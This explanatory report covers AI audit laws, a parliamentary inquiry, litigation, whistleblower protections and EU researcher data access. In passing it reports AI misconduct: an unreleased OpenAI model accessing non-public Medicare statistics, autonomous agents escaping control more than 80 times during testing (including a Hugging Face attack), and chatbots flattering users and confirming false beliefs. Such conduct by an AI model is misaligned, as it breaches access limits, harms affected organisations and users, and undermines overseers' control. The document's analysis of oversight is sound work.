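|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with extra duties for systemic risk | The Commission for its own evaluations, the company for those under the code | A summary of training data, and safety summaries in some cases | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the largest models, with audits for those above $500 million in revenue | The company, within the independence rules | Framework, model reports, audit summary and redacted audit report | Civil penalties |
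| California SB 53 | The same kinds of developer | No audit required | Framework and model reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | No audit required | Framework and model reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California has since begun to regulate the auditors themselves. The journalist Richard Ramos reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. An earlier version of AB 1405 set minimum standards for audits carried out under other state laws, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). A registry can help a developer find a qualified auditor, but SB 53 still doesn't require the developer to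 hire one.

### The White House Accord and the FRONTIER Act

At the federal level, companies have made promises that nobody can enforce in court. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it would give a court no grounds to step in if a signatory dismissed its auditor. It may already have had some effect, since OpenAI tied its November agreements with evaluators to it.

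In June 2026 a bipartisan bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, proposed mandatory audits twice a year. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would also have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, and House Democrats rejected it within hours.

The FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill, followed in July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), its requirements would include independent audits and incident reports, and would vary with the developer's size. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, says the government would license competing verifiers and could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable. Verifiers would have to decide whether a company had done enough to reduce catastrophic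 risk, which is more demanding than checking whether it followed its own framework. Fathom supports the bill but thinks it leaves the government too few ways to make a company act before a catastrophe is imminent.

In September OpenAI backed the bill's audit requirement, but not the whole bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress passes an equivalent audit rule, Illinois can let developers comply with the federal rule instead of the state's.

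### The Australian hearing on the Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics on a website of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August while reviewing its training incidents. It e-mailed the government at a publicly listed address on 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The company said the model hadn't accessed any personal health records. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack could not have covered this incident, because its agreement with OpenAI covered events only from 26 June onward.

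A parliamentary committee questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, in Sydney on 6 October. He apologised and said the company had wanted more facts before contacting anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's e-mail. The government had therefore depended on the company to learn that somebody had entered its systems. It is considering mandatory reporting of such breaches, which Kwon said OpenAI would welcome.

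The committee could question a senior executive in public and ask follow-up questions, which a blog post doesn't allow. But Sam Altman declined to appear, and the committee relied mainly on Kwon's account of what the model had done. Kwon said OpenAI had found no further incidents involving Australian websites. An Anthropic executive told the same hearing that his company had found no cases like OpenAI's. Anyone checking either statement would need the companies' logs.

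Outsiders can also scrutinize the authorities. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported on e-mails and texts showing delays and worries in Canberra.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California went further on 16 November, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable".

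California makes two claims against OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first is that OpenAI broke the state's law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that its testing was a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community. No court has ruled on either claim.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta calls these "80 known incidents", but they are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state also alleges that nobody outside OpenAI knows the full extent of the problem because the company hasn't been open about it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), which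 carries an Associated Press story.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered that the suit singled out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the attack, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. If companies that report their failures attract lawsuits, others may report less, which is one reason to make reporting compulsory. The state would presumably reply that disclosing conduct doesn't excuse it.

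Bonta's office had served OpenAI with a subpoena in October. The subpoena was a legal demand, whereas METR had to negotiate the questions for its investigation. If the case proceeds, the state can also seek internal documents through discovery.

The state wants the judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court could count violations differently, but an order to change how the company tests its models would probably matter more.

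### Protection for employees who report

All these inquiries would be more effective with help from people inside the company. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees, mainly those responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents, for reporting a substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the Act. These employees can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or managers with authority over them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

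Illinois has similar protections, and Davis Wright Tremaine considers its rules on internal reporting stronger. The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act.

These laws might give limited help to someone like the three researchers OpenAI dismissed. Talking to METR, as Tomek Korbak did, probably isn't a protected report under SB 53, because an outside evaluator isn't a public authority. His earlier warnings about monitoring could count if they went to managers and concerned a catastrophic risk. A court would then have to decide whether they were the real reason for the dismissal.

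SB 53 gives even less protection to an employee who knows that the company released an assistant despite signs that it flattered users, since flattery is unlikely to count as a catastrophic risk. General whistleblower laws may apply if the employee reasonably believes that the company deceived its customers.

### Where ordinary people can complain

The Illinois law requires the state to set up a way for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident, and SB 53 does the same in California. In Illinois, the person must give the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies. The authorities must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. Incident reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, though the state will publish anonymised totals from 2029.

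The Act's definition covers events such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. It wouldn't cover an assistant telling someone that vaccines contain tracking chips. People harmed by a violation can't sue under the Act, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). But developers must publish a way for people to contact them whenever they release a new model.

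In the EU, anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the AI Act can complain to a national market surveillance authority. However, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and for these the Act gives a specific right of complaint only to businesses that build on them. People can also complain to a data protection authority about how their own data is handled, for example if a chatbot falsely says they committed a crime. They can go to court if the authority tells them nothing for three months, which puts more pressure on it to answer than most other routes do.

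For American users, a consumer complaint to a state attorney general probably suits the false-beliefs case best, because general consumer law doesn't require a catastrophe. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October allege that ChatGPT encourages paranoia and deceives adults by giving dangerous medical advice. One complaint rarely leads to a lawsuit, but an office that receives many similar ones has a reason to investigate.

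### Cost, immature standards and box-ticking

Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They stress that these figures are very uncertain. Audits also take staff time, and companies that volunteer for them take on expense and work that less careful rivals avoid. A legal requirement removes that disadvantage among the companies it covers.

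Cost is a weak objection to audits for companies large enough to fall under Illinois's audit duty. An AAL-2 audit costs about $1 million, or 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue at which that duty begins. OpenAI told Australians that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review its records for misbehaving agents, so two days of that review cost about as much as the audit.

A shortage of qualified people is harder to solve. An auditor needs to understand AI testing, security and company governance, and many experts work for the companies or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, combining specialist firms under a lead auditor, and allowing former employees to take limited roles. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which know the practice but could also get work from more auditing.

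The best objection to making audits compulsory now is the lack of settled standards. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Brundage and colleagues concede that nobody has yet agreed on sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier AI. Two honest auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same company. Illinois has left time to develop standards by starting its audits in 2028. Early audits would also help, provided that readers don't treat a pass as proof of safety.

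Companies could game detailed audit standards. If auditors check only that a sycophancy test exists, a company can pass with a poor one. If they require a particular score, the company can train its model to do well on that test. Brundage and colleagues suggest setting general goals, updating the audit methods as models change, and using tests that the company can't see in advance. They also want a body that can inspect auditors and revoke their credentials, like the one the United States created for financial auditing after the Enron scandal.

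Even good auditors can become lenient if the company they examine also chooses and pays them, as it does under the Illinois law. Auditors whose pay doesn't depend on the result can still hope to be hired again next year. Brundage and colleagues want the field to move towards other ways of paying auditors, and would require these at AAL-3 and above.

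## Access the developer does not control

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the evaluators who now work inside them, and Illinois will let developers choose the auditors it requires. Nearly all of these outsiders study whether AI could cause a catastrophe. A psychologist studying whether chatbots make lonely people dependent, or a reporter checking whether chatbots give women worse medical advice than they give men, usually has no more access than any other customer. For such people to get access reliably, somebody other than the developer would have to decide who receives it. The European Union already does this for large social media companies and search engines, and in January 2027 its rules will apply to ChatGPT.

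### Research on everyday harms

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, gives four examples of independent evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Irregular and the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on safety and security audits. None of the four specialises in bias, bad advice or dependence. Governments have similar priorities. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025 in areas critical to security, and in 2025 the US government refocused its testing centre on national security.

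Companies have a commercial reason to prefer research on catastrophic risks, though those risks may well deserve the most attention. In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) examined access arrangements at six developers. They concluded that developers act as gatekeepers, which lets them favour research that suits their priorities or threatens their business less. Unlike a study of bioweapons, a study of flattery could threaten something customers like, as OpenAI's trial users liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Companies do sometimes study such subjects. OpenAI studied emotional use of ChatGPT with the MIT Media Lab, but that study needed OpenAI's agreement.

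Researchers who study everyday harms, such as bad advice, need records of what ordinary people asked and the answers they got, whereas evaluators of hacking ability want the model before release. Anthropic's agreement with METR does not give METR access to customer data, and even the deepest access level that Charnock and colleagues propose does not list usage logs. Giving more people the contracts that evaluators have now would therefore not help these researchers much.

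Harrington and Vermeulen made seven recommendations to companies. Other researchers had also covered most of these, including subsidised API access, a safe harbor and stable model versions. They also asked companies to develop ways of collecting usage data from volunteers. A company could adopt all seven and still choose who benefits. Their eighth recommendation, addressed to policymakers, was a researcher access programme with an independent intermediary.

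### How Article 40 works

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 makes them share two kinds of data with researchers. Paragraph 12 covers data already public on the service. Paragraph 4 covers internal data, which only "vetted" researchers can get. They can get it only to study systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to public health or elections, and what companies do about those risks.

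The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out how researchers get internal data:

1. The researchers look through a catalogue of data that the company has to publish. The catalogue needn't be complete, and they can ask for things it leaves out.
2. They apply through an online portal, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one in the country where the company has its EU base. The DSA calls these regulators Digital Services Coordinators.
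3. The coordinator in the company's country decides, normally within 80 working days. It checks that each applicant belongs to a research organisation and is independent of relevant commercial interests. It also checks who funds the project, why the team needs the data, how the team will protect it, and whether the team has promised to publish the results free of charge.
4. If the application passes, the coordinator sends the company a "reasoned request" with a deadline and conditions of access, and publishes a summary.
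5. The company can ask for changes on two grounds. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would seriously endanger the service's security or confidential information. The coordinator rules on this.
6. A company that disagrees can propose mediation, which it has to pay for. If mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands, though the company can go to court at any stage.
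7. The company provides the data with documentation explaining it, and can't restrict which analytical tools the researchers use.

The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, advises researchers in its guide *Vetted Researcher Data Access* to first consider whether public data would be enough. Researchers don't need to be based in the EU as long as they study risks there, according to the Weizenbaum Institute. The Irish law firm Matheson says a company that thinks a researcher is not entitled to any data may have to appeal under Irish broadcasting law, within tight time limits.

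### The first applications

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes an application that a team from two Dutch universities made on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The team wanted TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, including internal guidelines for enforcing TikTok's rules. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. They applied to the Dutch regulator, but TikTok's EU base is in Ireland, so the Irish regulator decided the application under Irish law.

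The application failed five of the seven criteria. The team hadn't proved that its members were researchers, because it had sent documents in a language that wasn't official in Ireland. The regulator also wanted more information on the team's commercial independence, data security, choice of data and time frames, and how it would publish without exposing personal information.

Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame their own preparation. They treated the application like a grant proposal, but it was a legal request that a company could challenge in court. They now advise involving the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. Few researchers have access to all of these people, and a small non-profit may employ none of them.

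By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) quotes an official's confirmation that no researcher had yet obtained access. In September, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) described the non-profit AlgorithmWatch as already using vetted access to study Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. AlgorithmWatch had announced its request in the procedure's first week, asking how many people still visit websites after searching. If it has since received the data, the process took at least half a year.

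The Commission can punish companies that don't cooperate. It fined X €120 million in a case partly about researchers' access to public data, as Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports. It hasn't yet had to show that it would also fine a company over access to internal data.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot under the DSA's strictest rules. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so as of December 2026 researchers cannot yet use Article 40 to demand ChatGPT's internal data. They can already use it to demand data on AI features inside services that the EU designated earlier, such as Google's search engine.

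The designation is based on ChatGPT's ability to search the web. OpenAI reported an average of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to March 2026, according to *ChatGPT je podle EU vyhledávač*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz. But people often use ChatGPT without searching for anything. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) interprets the decision as covering ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its conversation. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who worked on the DSA, has warned that some of the chatbot's risks fall outside the strictest duties.

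Vermeulen and Lemoine are more hopeful. The decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and the DSA requires OpenAI to assess risks from its service and "related systems", which could include the chat function. The Commission will probably have to settle whether it does as it supervises the company. The DSA clearly applies if somebody asks whether vaccines contain tracking chips and ChatGPT looks it up. It is less clear whether it applies to long conversations like Allan Brooks's, where the danger came from the conversation itself.

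### A request about false beliefs

Suppose three researchers at a Dutch university apply in April 2027 to find out whether ChatGPT confirmed false health beliefs more often in March than in February. They limit the request to chats in which ChatGPT searched the web, so that OpenAI can't object that other chats are out of scope. OpenAI's European company is in Dublin, so the Irish regulator would presumably handle the case.

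| Stage | What somebody has to decide | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Whether the team and its purpose qualify | The Irish regulator, perhaps with a Dutch opinion |
| Access level | Which data the team gets, and in how much detail | The Irish regulator, after considering both sides' proposals |
| Secure environment | Where the team works and who runs the system | The Irish regulator |
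| Objections | Whether to change the request | The Irish regulator, or a court if OpenAI sues |
| Analysis | What counts as confirming a false belief | The researchers |
| Company response | Whether OpenAI's comments justify a correction | The researchers, within the conditions of access |
| Publication | What to publish, and when | The researchers, who have promised free access to their results |
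| Consequences | Whether OpenAI has broken the DSA | The European Commission |

The team asks for 10,000 random health chats from each month, a log of changes to the product, and results from any trials of those changes. The Commission's rules list change logs and trial results among the data researchers can request. These could help explain why the rate rose and show whether OpenAI had expected the increase. Article 40 gives researchers access to data, though, so it wouldn't oblige OpenAI to keep February's model available for new tests.

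The regulator could require the team to work in a secure environment, a system that lets approved people analyse data without taking it away. OpenAI or a third party could run this system. The operator has to log who looked at what and provide enough computing power for the project. The researchers would have good reason to ask for a third party, because the logs might otherwise let OpenAI follow their analysis as it developed.

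Next the team has an AI model grade the chats. Suppose ChatGPT confirmed a false belief in 200 of March's 10,000 chats, and the grader catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 180 real failures and 98 other chats by mistake, so more than a third of the 278 flagged chats would be false alarms. The researchers therefore read the flagged chats themselves, without knowing which month each came from. They also read a random sample of the rest to estimate how many failures the grader missed.

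The researchers then send OpenAI a draft. The company might reply that its users had changed, for example because a measles outbreak in March brought in more worried parents. That is a serious objection, and the researchers can test it by comparing similar questions across the two months. Asking for comments is sensible even when nothing requires it, but the researchers should decide what to change.

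The team publishes its rates, its grading instructions and OpenAI's reply, but no chats. Goanta and Iamnitchi see this as a problem because peer reviewers normally can't examine data that the contract restricts to the research team. A second vetted team could repeat the analysis in the same environment, but it would need its own approval.

The process could be slow. The regulator can take 16 weeks to decide, and mediation can add another 13 if OpenAI objects and asks for it. OpenAI has five working days to ask, the talks may start up to 20 working days later, and they can last 40 more. Logs still let researchers look back at February, but the record is incomplete. OpenAI normally erases chats that users delete, so if people are quicker to delete embarrassing conversations, the sample will contain too few of them.

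### Trade secrets, misuse and privacy

Developers object that outsiders could expose trade secrets. The Commission answers that commercial considerations can justify stricter conditions but don't automatically justify refusing access. This approach works well when the finding is a rate, because knowing that ChatGPT confirmed 2% of false health beliefs doesn't help a competitor build a better model. It works less well for change logs, because a secure environment stops researchers from copying a file, but they can still remember what was in it and later take a job with a rival.

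Misuse is a bigger worry with deeper access. Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that lasts longer than it should

They rate these risks for six kinds of access, from sending queries to using the company's computing infrastructure. Their controls follow familiar security principles, such as giving people only the access their task requires, for a limited time, and planning as if a breach will happen. Google supported the project, whose workshops included both AI companies and evaluators. The work covers evaluation companies and independent researchers, but not regulators' own investigations.

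The team with the health chats would have no model to steal or manipulate, so most of the list doesn't apply to it. Hospitals and statistical offices also have to manage the remaining risks when they share sensitive records.

Evaluators with deeper access need to protect confidential information much more carefully. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the people evaluating it can see its output. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also warns them in its policy that confirming they don't have access to something can reveal information.

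Despite its layers of protection, METR had to disclose in August that attackers had stolen an API key and probed its public infrastructure. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, which is some evidence that the protections worked, although METR is judging its own defences. Most university departments couldn't afford similar precautions. One well-protected organisation running a secure environment for many teams would be cheaper, but it would be a more attractive target.

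Privacy is the hardest objection to answer, because the people at risk are users who never agreed to take part. Researchers have misused personal data before, as when Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained the data of millions of Facebook users through an academic's app. Removing names from the data doesn't fully protect people.

Under the EU rules, applicants for personal data must state a legal basis for using it and show that they have assessed the risks. In the example, the researchers would read a few hundred chats from each month instead of all 10,000, which reduces the intrusion but doesn't remove it. It also matters that OpenAI's own systems already process these chats, and that a US court ordered the company to give 20 million of them to its opponents in a lawsuit. But a regulator could reasonably refuse to release the text of chats if counts would answer the researchers'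 question.

### Who settles disputes over redactions

METR can publicly object when Anthropic removes a passage from one of its reports, but nobody can overrule Anthropic, so the passage stays hidden. Under Article 40, by contrast, if a company and the regulator can't agree, the regulator's decision applies unless a court changes it.

That procedure concerns access to data, but it could be adapted to disputes over a report's wording. An independent reviewer could read the disputed passage in confidence, hear both sides and rule by a fixed date, at the company's expense. The EU's mediation rules already require an impartial mediator with relevant expertise and limit how long the talks can last.

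Companies could fairly object that wrongly publishing a secret is worse than wrongly withholding a passage, because publication can't be undone. A disputed passage could therefore stay sealed while the company appeals. The conditions of access under Article 40 can also include a non-disclosure agreement, which could give the company back its control over publication if it is badly drafted.

### Who pays

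TÜV, the German inspection bodies that now certify cars and medical devices, offer one alternative to having developers pay their own auditors. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and killed one person, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. That association grew into the first TÜV.

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that each leading AI company pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. As a warning, they cite Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at Enron while auditing the company and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

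Even the smallest of those contributions would buy several audits at the $1 million or more that Brundage and colleagues estimate for an AAL-2 audit. But boiler owners had a stronger reason than AI developers to want honest inspections, since an explosion destroyed their own property. An assistant that confirms people's false beliefs may please them while harming them, so its maker has less reason to pay someone to look for the problem. Companies could also leave a voluntary fund. A levy required by law would prevent that, although politicians could then cut the budget.

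Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to rotate between companies after a set period, as British rules require for listed companies' auditors. With so few qualified evaluators, rotation could replace assessors who know a company's systems with ones who have to learn them.

Donations avoid dependence on developers, but Koivula and Tlaie consider them unpredictable and insufficient. METR's finances are better evidence that donations are unpredictable than that they are insufficient. Over six months it secured about $71 million in commitments, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Commitments can cover several years, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but METR doesn't seem short of money. But its donors are paying for work on catastrophic risk, and that money won't help a team studying whether chatbots give poor people worse advice about debt.

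### Reporters without a licence

Any scheme that vets people suits reporters badly. Under Article 40, applicants for internal data must belong to a research organisation, which excludes most journalists. A reporter at a commercial newspaper might also struggle to show independence from commercial interests. Few editors can wait 80 working days. The regulator also tells the company about each successful request and publishes the topic, which could end an investigation before it starts.

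Widening the definition of a researcher would solve some of this, but it would also let an official decide which journalists may investigate a company. That official might not approve a reporter who had criticised the regulator. A safe harbor that protects anyone who follows its rules, along with more public data, would serve reporters better because neither depends on approval.

The safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed comes close, although its protection against suspension might not cover reporters. Public data is the bigger gap for chatbots. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that Article 40 will give researchers, including those at non-profits, a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. On a social network that includes millions of posts, but most ChatGPT conversations are private. To fill that gap, OpenAI would have to publish information it now withholds,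 such as a dated log of product changes and regular counts of known failures. A reporter who found ChatGPT endorsing more vaccine myths in March could then look up what OpenAI had changed shortly before and ask the company what its tests had shown.
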